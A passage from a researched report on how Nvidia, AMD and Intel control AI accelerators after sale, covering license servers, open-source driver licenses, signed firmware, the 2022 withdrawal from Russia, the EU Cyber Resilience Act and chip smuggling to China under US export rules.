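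An operator can also give a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called pass-through. Nvidia's guides are less clear about the licenses this requires, so a company doing it would need to ask Nvidia what it owes. A November 2025 copy of Nvidia's licensing guide requires a workstation or compute license for pass-through on Linux. The release 16 guide mentions only the workstation license, and neither guide's list of enforcement methods covers AI computing in pass-through mode.

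The contract requires customers to pay for AI Enterprise even when they use it on bare metal, but Nvidia would have to discover any underpayment through an audit or a usage report. For example, its product terms for virtual GPU software let it ask by email, at most once a month, for a count of the software in use and the start and end dates of each use. Where Nvidia relies on the contract alone, its diagnostic tool shows the graphics product as licensed even if the customer never borrowed a license.

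The license servers therefore offer little control over the AI work that would worry a government most. Someone training a large model wants thousands of whole GPUs working together and has no reason to split them. A virtual GPU is more likely to run a student's experiment or a small company's chatbot. Some dangerous uses might still fit on one, such as running an existing model to find software vulnerabilities, but the user could usually rent a whole GPU elsewhere.

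### Intel's paid features

Intel tried selling features of its server processors after customers had bought the chips, under the name Intel On Demand. It manufactured some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors with features that stayed switched off until the customer paid. Intel offered one-time activation, either at manufacture or as a later upgrade, or metered activation, with charges based on use. The features included circuits that speed up encryption, compression and moving data, as well as Software Guard Extensions, which protects sensitive data from other software on the same machine.

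The processor enforced the purchase. After paying, a customer loaded a signed activation file into the chip, which switched the feature on at the next restart. A permanent activation never needed renewal, so Intel had no control over the feature after selling it. With metering, the customer kept paying, but someone had to keep measuring and reporting use.

Intel appears to have abandoned Software Defined Silicon. It archived the program's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* found that documentation had disappeared. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not include the scheme. These are strong signs, but they are not an announcement by Intel.

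Customers seem to have disliked paying for parts of a chip they already owned. Intel got the same reaction about fifteen years earlier, when it sold codes that unlocked extra cache and a feature called Hyper-Threading on one cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6950. According to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*, the press and enthusiasts attacked the scheme and Intel soon dropped it. The article argues that buyers expect to get all of a chip's physical capabilities when they buy it and regard software licenses as a separate matter.

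That may explain why Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses have lasted while Intel's activations did not. An unlicensed Nvidia accelerator still runs at full speed for a customer who does not split it, so the subscription looks like payment for an extra program. Competition probably mattered too, because a company that resented On Demand could buy server processors from AMD, whereas leaving Nvidia would have meant giving up CUDA.

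### A limit fixed at sale and a license that expires

The mining limiter worked without any contact between the card and Nvidia. This made it suitable for gaming cards, which Nvidia sells by the million to people it doesn't know. It also meant that Nvidia set the same limit for everyone when it designed the product and could not treat one owner differently from another. For example, it could not have further slowed the cards of a miner who was stealing electricity, or lifted the limit for a researcher studying Ethereum.

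When a license expires, the vendor can decide whether to renew it. The vendor can cut off a customer simply by not renewing, without finding the machine or persuading anyone to install an update. The proposal for offline licensing, in which the chip itself would need an unexpired license to work, would let the vendor cut off every use of an accelerator this way.

The vendor's control depends on who runs the license server. With the cloud service, Nvidia could presumably refuse renewals on its own, although the documented controls for disabling a server or releasing licenses are for the customer's administrators. The service's records identify individual machines by name and network address, so Nvidia might be able to single one out. The records don't show what the machine is computing, and if the customer is a neocloud, they may not show which tenant is using it.

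A customer with its own license server is much harder to cut off, because its licenses may have up to three years left and Nvidia cannot reach the server to cancel them. Nvidia has tightened this arrangement through updates. Release 18 of the virtual GPU software requires license server version 3.4 or later, and customers who upgrade to that version must also install a new license file, which carries the three-year limit. Customers accepted the expiry date to get the new software. Others could stay on an older release, at least until they bought accelerators it did not support.

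Either way, the software that checks the license runs on a server the customer controls. The customer could try to tamper with it, but that would breach Nvidia's rule against bypassing technical limits. For a customer who only wants to keep computing, it is easier, and apparently lawful, to stop splitting its GPUs, reinstall the servers with the ordinary driver, and run its AI work on bare metal.

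## AMD's open-source drivers and the firmware that stays closed

Nvidia's driver license gives it a legal claim against an operator that breaks the terms, even if the claim is slow to enforce. AMD has given up most of this kind of claim by publishing nearly all the software for its accelerators as open source, which anyone may read, use, change and pass on. AMD keeps the firmware closed, and its chips check firmware before running it, so most of its remaining technical control comes from the firmware.

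### The licenses for the driver and ROCm

Linux includes AMD's driver, so an operator can get it with the operating system and never deal with AMD. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, runs on top of the driver. AMD licenses each part of this software separately. AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists more than sixty components, most of them under the MIT license. These are some of the main ones:

| Software | What it does | License |
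|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel driver | Lets programs use the chip | GNU General Public License (GPL) 2.0 |
| HIP and most mathematical libraries | Let developers write and run AI programs | MIT |
| ROCR runtime | Passes work from programs to the driver | University of Illinois/NCSA |
| Compiler | Turns source code into instructions for the chip | Apache |
| ROCprof Trace Decoder | Helps developers analyze performance | Separate agreement, compiled form only |

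AMD's *ROCm license* (2026) reproduces the full text of the MIT license, which is only a few sentences long. Anyone who obtains a copy of the software may use, change, publish and sell it if they keep the copyright notice and the license text. The license has no equivalent of Nvidia's rules on hosting, audits or data centers.

The GPL is stricter about sharing code, since anyone who distributes a modified driver must make the source code available. But it places no limits on running the program, and it forbids anyone who passes the program on from adding restrictions. AMD therefore could not put a ban on data-center use on its Linux driver like the one Nvidia put on its GeForce driver.

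### Why AMD cannot recall a published version

AMD can stop publishing ROCm or release the next version under stricter terms, but people who already have the current version may keep using it as long as they comply with its license. The MIT license has no expiry date and no clause that lets AMD cancel it, and Apache 2.0 calls its copyright grant irrevocable. The GPL 2.0 ends the rights of someone who breaks its terms, but people who got their copies from that person keep their own rights if they comply.

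The MIT license does not contain the word "irrevocable", and some American lawyers have argued that a copyright owner can withdraw a permission it gave for free. AMD would probably struggle to persuade a court of this after encouraging businesses to build on its code for years. Even if it won, it would have to find everyone who had a copy.

AMD also benefits from the rule that a company cannot take back code it has published as open source. Its RCCL library, which lets accelerators exchange data during a training run, is adapted from an open-source Nvidia library that Nvidia might prefer its main rival did not have.

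### The withdrawal of ZLUDA

In August 2024, AMD got open-source code for ZLUDA, a translation layer for CUDA programs, withdrawn. Andrzej Janik started the project in 2020 for Intel's GPUs. AMD hired him as a contractor in 2022 to adapt it for its Radeon graphics cards, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Develops ROCm-based Solution to Run Unmodified NVIDIA's CUDA Binaries* (2024). AMD paid for the work for two years without publicizing it, Larabel reported in *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* (2024).

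AMD then decided not to turn ZLUDA into a product. Janik's agreement allowed the code to become open source if the contract ended, and Janik published it in February 2024. Six months later AMD's lawyers claimed that the company's email approving the release was not legally binding, and Janik took the code down. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* suggests that AMD feared trouble over Nvidia's restrictions on translation layers, but this is the reporter's inference, and Janik had received no messages from Nvidia.

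The dispute was about whether Janik had the right to publish the code. If AMD owned the code and had never validly approved its release, Janik could not license it, so people who had downloaded it had no license. If the email was a valid approval, those people could keep using their copies. No court decided the question, because Janik complied. ROCm users have much less to worry about, since AMD publishes ROCm itself and could hardly deny approving its release.

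Janik went back to the code from before AMD's involvement and rebuilt the project with money from an unnamed sponsor. The new version was meant to focus on AI programs and support GPUs from several makers (Tom's Hardware, *CUDA-beating ZLUDA breathes new life with financial backing from unknown party*). Version 6 came out on June 29, 2026 (Open Source For You, *ZLUDA v6 Update Brings Nvidia PhysX Boost To AMD Radeon GPUs*). By then the project had lost that sponsor too. Janik now calls ZLUDA a "weekend project" and works on whatever he finds most entertaining, including effects in old video games (Tom's Hardware, *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*).

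Copies of the withdrawn code probably survive, but according to ZLUDA's *FAQ*, which predates version 6, the project won't help with the old versions "for legal reasons". The *FAQ* also rules out support for server-class GPUs, so the rebuilt ZLUDA may be of no use on AMD's AI accelerators. AMD's request set the project back considerably, but it did not stop anyone's chip from working.

### The closed firmware and its signature check

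AMD's open driver cannot start a chip without closed firmware. The driver loads several firmware files into the chip each time the machine starts. In an error log from Geerling's *Using AMD GPUs on Raspberry Pi without recompiling Linux*, the driver cannot find the file for the chip's security processor and so fails to set up that processor.

AMD lets anyone install, copy and distribute its closed firmware files free of charge, but only in compiled form, and it forbids reverse engineering. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, distributes the firmware under these terms. The license has no termination clause, so AMD would find it hard to recall even these closed files.

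The license does require users to comply with American export law, including its limits on destinations, end users and end uses. But this requirement appears in a notice at the end, separate from the conditions on the permission to copy. Under the distinction the court drew in *MDY v. Blizzard*, someone who broke export law would not clearly be infringing AMD's copyright. The government could still prosecute them under export law.

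AMD's technical control comes from the security processor, which "validates and loads" firmware for the chip's other parts, according to Linux kernel documentation. In March 2024, this control limited Tiny Corp, an American startup that builds AI computers from gaming cards. The company had found bugs in the firmware that schedules work on the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, but could only wait for AMD to release a patch (Tom's Hardware, *Tiny Corp is 70% confident that AMD will make at least some of its firmware open source*). Tiny Corp put its AMD machines on hold, complaining that the firmware was "complex, undocumented, closed source, and signed" (Phoronix, *Tiny Corp Puts Their AMD-Powered Compute Boxes "On Hold"*).

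AMD responded in April by promising to publish documentation for the scheduling firmware and then its source code (Larabel, 2024, *AMD Working To Release MES Documentation & Source Code*). It released the documentation while the source code was apparently still under review (Phoronix, *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*). The source code would have helped Tiny Corp find the bugs, but to run a corrected version, Tiny Corp would also have needed AMD to sign the new firmware or let the card accept it unsigned. Tiny Corp understood this and asked for firmware that was both open and installable.

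Tiny Corp's small team of programmers also wrote its own driver. tinygrad's *AM Driver* describes how the driver replaces AMD's on two recent generations of Radeon cards and bypasses the scheduler, sending work straight to the part of the chip that runs it. The driver still depends on AMD's firmware, which it has to load into the card.

### Nouveau and Nvidia's signed firmware

The clearest example of what a signature requirement can do is Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's cards that volunteers began writing without the company's help. A graphics card starts at a low clock speed, and the driver raises the speed when there is work to do. The card then gets hotter, so the fan has to speed up. From the GeForce GTX 900 series onward, Nvidia's cards accepted only signed firmware for fan control, and Nvidia did not supply Nouveau's developers with that firmware.

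*Nouveau* (Herbst, 2016), a set of slides by one of the driver's developers, lists fan control on these cards among the missing features for this reason. Herbst had written code that raised the clock speed of the GTX 900 cards anyway, but it was suitable only for laptops, cards without fans, and cards whose fans the user controlled separately (Phoronix, *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*), because other cards could have overheated.

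Owners of the next generation, Pascal, were worse off. Nvidia provided enough signed firmware for Nouveau to draw 3D graphics on these cards, but they stayed at the speed set at startup, which was "usually very low" (Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*). When Phoronix tested them in 2017, it found their performance "rather abysmal". Phoronix's *Nouveau Re-Clocked With DRM-Next Linux 4.12 + Mesa 17.2-dev* advised people who wanted to play games with Nouveau to use older cards. The newest it could recommend was the GTX 750, the last that did not require signed firmware.

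Nvidia's own driver ran all these cards at full speed, so owners could solve the problem by accepting Nvidia's license. The signature requirement makes that license harder to avoid, because an operator that lost its right to use Nvidia's driver could not expect the same performance from an independent one. Nvidia created this limit by not supplying a file, without disabling anything. However, the limit affected every Nouveau user with the same model of card from the day they bought it, so it is not an example of a vendor slowing down a particular customer's working machine.

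A commenter in the forum thread on Phoronix's *Red Hat Experimenting With "NVK" Nouveau Open-Source Vulkan Driver* says that people who modify Nintendo's Switch game console, which contains an Nvidia chip, had found ways around the signature check. The commenter adds that Nouveau's maintainers refused to accept their work. If so, the check kept Nouveau's volunteers out partly because they were unwilling to break it, and a government-backed AI developer might be less reluctant.

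In May 2022 Nvidia published open-source kernel modules, the part of its driver that runs inside the core of Linux. These still need closed, signed firmware, which runs on a processor within the GPU and does much of the work the driver used to do. Nouveau can also use this firmware, which lets it manage clock speeds properly on Turing cards (introduced in 2018) and later ones. In the same Phoronix thread, Herbst seems to confirm that older cards will not benefit.

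AMD and Nvidia now each have an open kernel driver that relies on closed firmware. They differ more in the software above the driver. Nvidia keeps most of CUDA closed, under licenses it can end, while AMD publishes the source code of most of ROCm.

### What AMD could still withhold

AMD cannot easily keep its published software from one customer. A blacklisted operator could still download the next version of Linux or ROCm, or get a copy from someone else. It could get the firmware files that come with Linux the same way.

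Accelerators also have firmware stored on their circuit boards, which the operator updates separately. AMD (2025) describes how to update its MI200 accelerators in a guide for server administrators. The update requires full control of the server's operating system and access to its management controller. AMD could refuse to give a particular customer these updates, but if the hardware checks only the signature, a copy obtained from another operator would presumably work too.

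An operator cut off from firmware updates might not miss them for some time. AMD (2026) lists fourteen firmware releases for its MI300X accelerator between July 2024 and May 2026. Seven came in the first five months, when the product was fairly new. There were none between August 2025 and April 2026, so a customer cut off that September would have missed nothing for about seven months. The only fix listed for the May 2026 release stops the system from sending a false temperature report when a GPU loses power or resets. A refusal to supply updates would matter much more if the firmware had a serious security flaw.

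Repairs are easier to withhold than software, because replacing a failed accelerator requires new hardware. If 5 percent of an operator's accelerators failed each year and AMD refused to replace them, the operator would have lost about a tenth after two years. AMD could also withdraw its engineers, who help large customers find faults and make their programs run faster. The customer's own engineers could use the source code to take over some of this work, but they would have to learn the code first and could not change the signed firmware.

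AMD also decides how long to support old chips and when to support new ones. It dropped its Vega graphics cards from a ROCm release, according to Neowin's *Amd rocm* page. Outside programmers can use the published code to try to keep an old card working. To support a new chip, they would need firmware that only AMD can sign, so AMD has the most control over chips that customers have not yet bought.

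### Location checks and remote disabling

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include AMD and Nvidia, has opposed a bill in the US Congress that would require vendors to verify where their advanced AI chips are. In March 2026 it called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that their company could meet the requirements. The association therefore does not necessarily speak for each member on feasibility, and AMD's own view may differ.

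If AMD had to add a location check or a way to disable accelerators remotely, it could not rely on its open driver, because an operator could delete the relevant lines and recompile it. AMD would have to put either feature in the signed firmware or in the chip itself. For accelerators already in use, it would also have to get operators to install the new firmware, as Nvidia would.

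## The withdrawal of Nvidia, AMD and Intel from Russia

AMD could refuse a customer repairs, engineers and new chips. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, AMD, Nvidia and Intel stopped selling to all customers in Russia. Yandex, Russia's main search company, and Sberbank, its largest bank, had already built supercomputers with Nvidia accelerators, and they kept them.

### From the end of sales to the closed office

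Nvidia stopped selling in Russia on March 4, 2022, according to Mezha.Media, which cites the Russian edition of Forbes. A spokesperson confirmed the decision but gave no reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the latest tech titan to suspend its Russia business* reports that the suspension covered all of Nvidia's products, from gaming cards to data-center chips. An AMD representative quoted in 3DTested's *AMD and Intel Halt Processor Sales to Russia and Belarus (Updated)* attributed AMD's suspension to sanctions by the United States and other countries.

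Intel stopped shipments to Russia and Belarus and then suspended all its business in Russia, where it had 1,200 employees. The suspension came in April, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia ends all activities in Russia*.

Nvidia kept its Russian office open for another seven months. More than 300 people worked there before the war, and about 240 remained on September 30, when the company told them that the office would close. Nvidia flew out those who agreed to move abroad on chartered planes and offered the others severance pay. On October 3 it announced that it was ending all activities in Russia because it could "no longer operate effectively there" (Lee, 2022, *Nvidia says it is ceasing all activities in Russia, relocating employees*, Reuters).

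Nvidia gave up fairly little revenue by leaving Russia, which accounted for about 2% of its sales, according to Kholodnova in *The technology company "Nvidia" has finally left Russia*. That is about $540 million a year, based on the $26.9 billion of revenue Nvidia reported for its fiscal 2022. A vendor would be much more reluctant to leave a country that bought a fifth of its chips.

### Which steps the law required

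On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States began requiring export licenses for many kinds of chips, computers and software sent to Russia. The rules covered only some of Nvidia's products, so the company went further than it legally had to when it stopped all sales, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel*. The rules also did not require Nvidia to close its Russian office.

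On August 26, 2022, the American government told Nvidia that, with immediate effect, it needed a license to send its A100, its forthcoming H100 or any system containing them to China or Russia. The order became public on August 31, when Converge Digest published *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022). Nvidia had by then sold nothing in Russia for almost six months, so the order made little immediate difference there, but the company now needed the government's permission to resume selling AI chips there.

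The rules on services came later and were narrower. From September 2024, the United States banned IT consultancy for customers in Russia, as well as support and cloud services for certain business-management and design software. These bans do not obviously cover free GPU drivers.

### Licenses, drivers and a gaming service

In mid-2022 Nvidia stopped selling and renewing licenses in Russia for Grid, its virtual GPU software, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited in Andreikovets's *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*. Cloud gaming companies suffered most. The founder of one of them, Loudplay, said a server with two Grid cards could serve eight players at once with the licenses but only two without them, presumably because each player then needed a whole card. Cloud gaming prices in Russia began to rise.

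Kommersant also warned of trouble for the supercomputers of Sberbank, Yandex and the telephone company MTS. Yandex replied that its supercomputer "continues to operate in standard mode", and MTS also expected no effect. Sberbank declined to comment. These responses are quoted in an anonymous repost of the Kommersant article, Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems.Nvidia's reason* (2022). Yandex and MTS had an interest in reassuring their customers, but their answers are plausible because large training runs use whole GPUs. According to the same post, Nvidia did not block licenses that customers had already bought.

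Nvidia seems to have kept offering its free drivers in Russia after it left. It was still publishing them in Russian, including a GeForce security update dated December 6, 2022, on its *Download Drivers* page. On October 23, 2024, users in Russia and Belarus complained that they could no longer download drivers from Nvidia's website or app. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) reported that a firewall rejected their requests, but that the downloads worked through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The next day, the downloads worked again without a VPN. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) presumes a technical error. Nvidia did not comment, so nobody outside the company can be sure of the cause, but it would be odd for a deliberate ban to last only one day.

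Intel apparently blocked driver downloads in Russia for a time. In January 2023 the technology press reported that Russian users could download its drivers again, and Intel described access to driver updates as part of its warranty obligations. If that was why it restored access, the warranties Intel gave when it sold the processors limited what it could withhold after it left Russia.

GeForce Now, Nvidia's cloud gaming service, was the easiest thing to stop because its games run on machines the provider controls, but it lasted nineteen months longer than chip sales. GFN.ru, the Russian partner that operated it, closed it on October 1, 2023, saying it could no longer provide the quality it wanted in "the current circumstances" (PC Gamer's *GeForce Now is shutting down in Russia*). Subscribers lost the service that day, but Russians who owned a GeForce card could keep playing games on it.

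### What an installed accelerator loses, and when

An installed accelerator loses no function on the day the vendor leaves, because it already has its driver and firmware, and ordinary AI work on it needs no contact with Nvidia. The operator does lose access to Nvidia's engineers, which matters most in a new installation that still has faults.

Nvidia publishes bulletins about security flaws in its drivers several times a year, so an operator that cannot get the corrected versions may be exposed within months to attackers who can read the same bulletins. A cluster on which one company's researchers train models behind a firewall is fairly safe, but the risk is greater in a cloud that rents GPUs to strangers, because a tenant might use a driver flaw to reach another tenant's data. Russian operators could probably still get ordinary drivers, with a VPN if necessary. Firmware for Nvidia's own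 servers is harder to get, because it comes through a support portal, and it is not publicly known whether Nvidia closed its Russian customers' accounts.

Without driver updates, new software takes longer to become unusable. Suppose an operator had been forced to keep the driver it was using in March 2022. CUDA 12 came out that December and ordinarily required a newer driver, though Nvidia offered a compatibility package for data-center chips. The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, kept publishing versions for CUDA 11 until 2025. The operator could therefore have run up-to-date PyTorch for about three years, though making other programs work alongside it would have taken more and more effort.

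Customers everywhere eventually lose vendor support for old products. Nvidia normally supports a production branch of its data-center driver for one year and a long-term branch for three, and customers move from branch to branch until a new one no longer supports their chip. CUDA 12 dropped the Tesla K80, a data-center chip from November 2014, in December 2022, and support for the last driver branch that could run it ended in 2024. Its owners got about eight years of new CUDA versions and almost ten of security fixes. A K80 still works with the old driver, but that driver may fail on a new version of Linux, and Nvidia won't fix it.

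The V100, the chip in Sberbank's older supercomputer, is also losing software support. Nvidia dropped it from CUDA 13 in August 2025 and plans to end support for the last driver branch that supports it in August 2028. The CUDA 13 change would have affected Sberbank even if it were based outside Russia.

Nvidia ended support for its old virtual GPU license server in the usual way. It gave notice on August 31, 2022, eleven months ahead, according to its virtual GPU news page. After July 31, 2023, it offered no fixes, security updates, downloads or technical help. Servers already installed kept working in a read-only mode, and customers could still convert them to the newer system, according to the end-of-life notice. Server makers end their own support separately, and Cisco (2023) published such a notice for an Nvidia GPU it had sold. Russian customers got days of warning instead of months,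 and Nvidia had no newer product to sell them.

Hardware failures do the most lasting damage. Yandex's largest listed machine, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100s, eight in each of its 199 servers (ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis*). If 3% of the working GPUs failed each year, an invented but modest rate, and Yandex could neither repair nor replace any, about 1,367 would be left after five years. If the failures were random and nobody moved a chip, only about 59 servers would still have all eight GPUs, because each server would have about a 30% chance (0.97 to the power of 40) of having no failures in that time. Technicians could fill 170 servers by stripping some to complete others. A competent operator can therefore keep most of its servers complete for years by using its own machines for spare parts. Independent workshops can also repair some boards, as they do for smuggled chips in China.

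If Yandex had the three-year warranty that Nvidia gave on its Tesla cards, coverage for a machine installed in 2021 would have ended in 2024 even if Nvidia had stayed in Russia.

### Russia's supercomputers after the withdrawal

TOP500 is a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The table compares the November 2021 ranks, from ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), with the June 2026 ranks, from TOP500 (2026). All four machines use A100s.

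| Machine | Owner | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 161 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 43 | 167 |

The machines fell in the rankings because other countries built faster ones. Chervonenkis has the same score on both lists, 21.53 petaflops, or 21.53 million billion calculations a second. The organizers carry an old result forward until the machine drops off the list or they learn that its owner has retired it. A rank in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a machine still runs, let alone at full strength. Sberbank's first Christofari, built in 2019 with V100s, was still on the list in June 2025, according to TOP500's *SberCloud*. There is no public report that any of these machines stopped because Nvidia left.

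Access to new chips made a much larger difference, as the example of Nebius shows. Nebius is a Dutch neocloud run by Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh, and its first supercomputer stands in a converted Yandex data center near Helsinki. In June 2025 it unveiled its second, in Iceland, with a peak performance of 338.49 petaflops, compared with 29.42 for Chervonenkis, then the top-ranked Russian machine (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Co-Founder Volozh's Dutch Tech Firm Unveils Second Supercomputer* (2025)). The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because companies submit their machines to the ranking voluntarily, and a Russian operator that had bought new accelerators through intermediaries would have good reason not to submit them.

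### New chips through intermediaries

Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, examined customs records from February 2022 onward and found that more than 300 companies had sold at least $108 million of Nvidia products to Russian buyers. Most of the products were already under American or European sanctions when they shipped. The sellers were in China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, and nearly 80 of them have appeared on sanctions lists, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Nvidia did not supply Russia directly, according to RBC-Ukraine's article on the same investigation, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

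Most of the sellers appear in the records only once, as Morales (2026) also notes in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*. Nvidia's usual threat to distributors is to cut them off, which is hard to use against a company set up for a single shipment because it has no future supply to lose. Nvidia has said it would do this to any distributor of its Jetson modules, small computers for robots and drones, that broke American export rules. Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson modules in Russian drones and in a cruise missile, whose module they dated to March 2025.

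As a measure of Russia's AI hardware, the $108 million is too broad, because it covers Nvidia products in general, and too low, because it appears to omit many servers that contain them. TechSpot also reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months of 2024, worth around $300 million, or nearly three times Yle's total. Trade records list H100s in 998 of them. The exports were legal under Indian rules. The servers were worth about $270,000 each, so those with H100s probably held eight apiece, or roughly 8,000 in total. That would be five times the number of A100s in Chervonenkis. The H100 is also a newer chip, which Nvidia had not yet begun to ship when it left Russia.

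Resellers now offer even newer chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Runli Tech, a company in Foshan, China, that advertises in Russian on Telegram. In October 2026 it offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, then in Malaysia, for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong. It also offered two servers with H200s, promising customs clearance and a full set of documents. WireScreen sells data to companies that need to check their trading partners, so it benefits from alarm about smuggling, and the advertisements do not prove that any of these servers were delivered. But trade data show that Runli Tech has sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years.

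Russian buyers have therefore been able to get new accelerators, but at a higher price and without Nvidia's warranty. The supply is also unreliable. RBC-Ukraine, citing the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, reports that Chinese intermediaries who supplied Russia with H100s and H200s ran short of stock and tried to order from an American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution.

### The European duty to provide security updates

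No law comparable to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliged Nvidia to keep sending security fixes to Russia. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to handle security flaws in their products and provide free security updates throughout a support period. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, after which it could prevent Nvidia from leaving a customer in the EU in the same way.

The support period must match how long people are expected to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Nvidia would struggle to argue for a four-year period on the grounds that data centers replace accelerators by then, because it supported the K80 for almost ten years and the act's preamble gives microprocessors as an example of products that often need more than five. Each update must also remain available for at least ten years after its release, or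 until the support period ends if that is later. If Nvidia sold an accelerator in Germany in January 2028 and released a fix for it in 2032, it would have to keep that fix available until 2042.

The act does not mention AI accelerators, but it very probably covers them. It applies to hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, including components sold separately, and it makes no exception for business customers. The supply chain complicates who owes the updates. If Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker in Taiwan, which ships the finished server to Germany under its own name, the server maker is the manufacturer of that server and owes the updates for everything in it. It would need a contract with Nvidia to get the chip's updates. Nvidia would more clearly owe updates for the driver, which it offers to European users itself.

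Accelerators sold in the EU before December 11, 2027, are exempt from the update duty unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. But since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in these older products.

A vendor that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Nvidia's data-center sales in the quarter to July 2026 were equivalent to $356 billion a year, so the maximum fine based on those sales alone would be about $8.9 billion.

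The act would let a vendor refuse to provide new chips, paid support, and updates that only add features or speed. It also requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what a product does. That would make it harder for Nvidia to add a new restriction to chips already in European data centers by bundling it with a fix that operators need.

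## Smuggled Nvidia chips in China and the refusal of support

Like Russian buyers, Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia accelerators through intermediaries, without the required American license. In July 2025, after the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China in three months, Nvidia said that building data centers from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Data centers need service and support, it argued, and it provides these only for authorized products.

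If Nvidia is right, smuggling should largely take care of itself, since few companies would keep paying for chips that soon stopped being useful.

### The rule against servicing a diverted chip

Nvidia refuses support partly because American law gives it little choice. Under *Part 764* of the export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, nobody may buy, use, store, transport "or otherwise service" an item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. The same ban appears elsewhere in the rules as General Prohibition Ten. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it has no license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain goods without applying for a license.

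Suppose a trader in Malaysia breaks the law by sending a server with eight H100s to Shanghai without a license, and one of the H100s fails a year later. If Nvidia knows how the server got there, it would also break the law by repairing the server. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would hurt Nvidia far more than the fine.

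The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the government may infer that awareness from someone's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Nvidia therefore cannot protect itself by not asking where a broken chip came from. But General Prohibition Ten does not require Nvidia to trace every chip it has sold, or to disable a chip it knows was smuggled.

BIS makes clear that the ban also covers people outside the United States. A Chinese operator that knowingly uses a smuggled chip violates the ban, and so does a workshop that knowingly repairs one. The American government can do little about either while they stay in China.

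The rule also stops Nvidia from using support to bargain. Without prior permission from BIS, for example, Nvidia could not offer to service a smuggled cluster in return for the owner agreeing to stop running a dangerous model.

As in Russia, Nvidia cannot easily withhold ordinary drivers, because it cannot tell which downloads will end up on diverted chips. When it refuses support, the owner mainly loses repairs and engineering help.

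### The scale of smuggling and the price of a smuggled chip

Under the Trump administration, the Department of Justice (2026) has charged seventeen people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". It gave this figure in a statement defending the government's record.

One of the largest cases involves Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors have indicted three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to export about $510 million of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. If each server held eight GPUs and cost $270,000, roughly the price of the Dell servers shipped from India to Russia, that would be about 1,900 servers and 15,000 GPUs. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for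 inspectors to count.

In another investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million of GPUs and accused two men of belonging to a smuggling network, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). A Texas businessman had already pleaded guilty in the investigation, which covered at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports. Prosecutors say the network relabeled GPUs with the name of a fictitious company. In Florida, the Department of Justice has charged four people over exports of Nvidia GPUs to China between September 2023 and November 2025.

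Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who are caught, so the total number of smuggled chips has to be estimated. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the total.

The prices also count against Nvidia's argument. According to the Financial Times, Chinese sellers were asking up to $489,000 for a rack with eight B200s, about 50 percent more than similar products cost in the United States. Someone who buys a GPU labeled with the name of a fictitious company has little reason to expect Nvidia to honor a warranty. Buyers paid the premium anyway, so they presumably thought an unsupported Nvidia chip was better than the Chinese chips they could get.

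### The repair trade in Shenzhen

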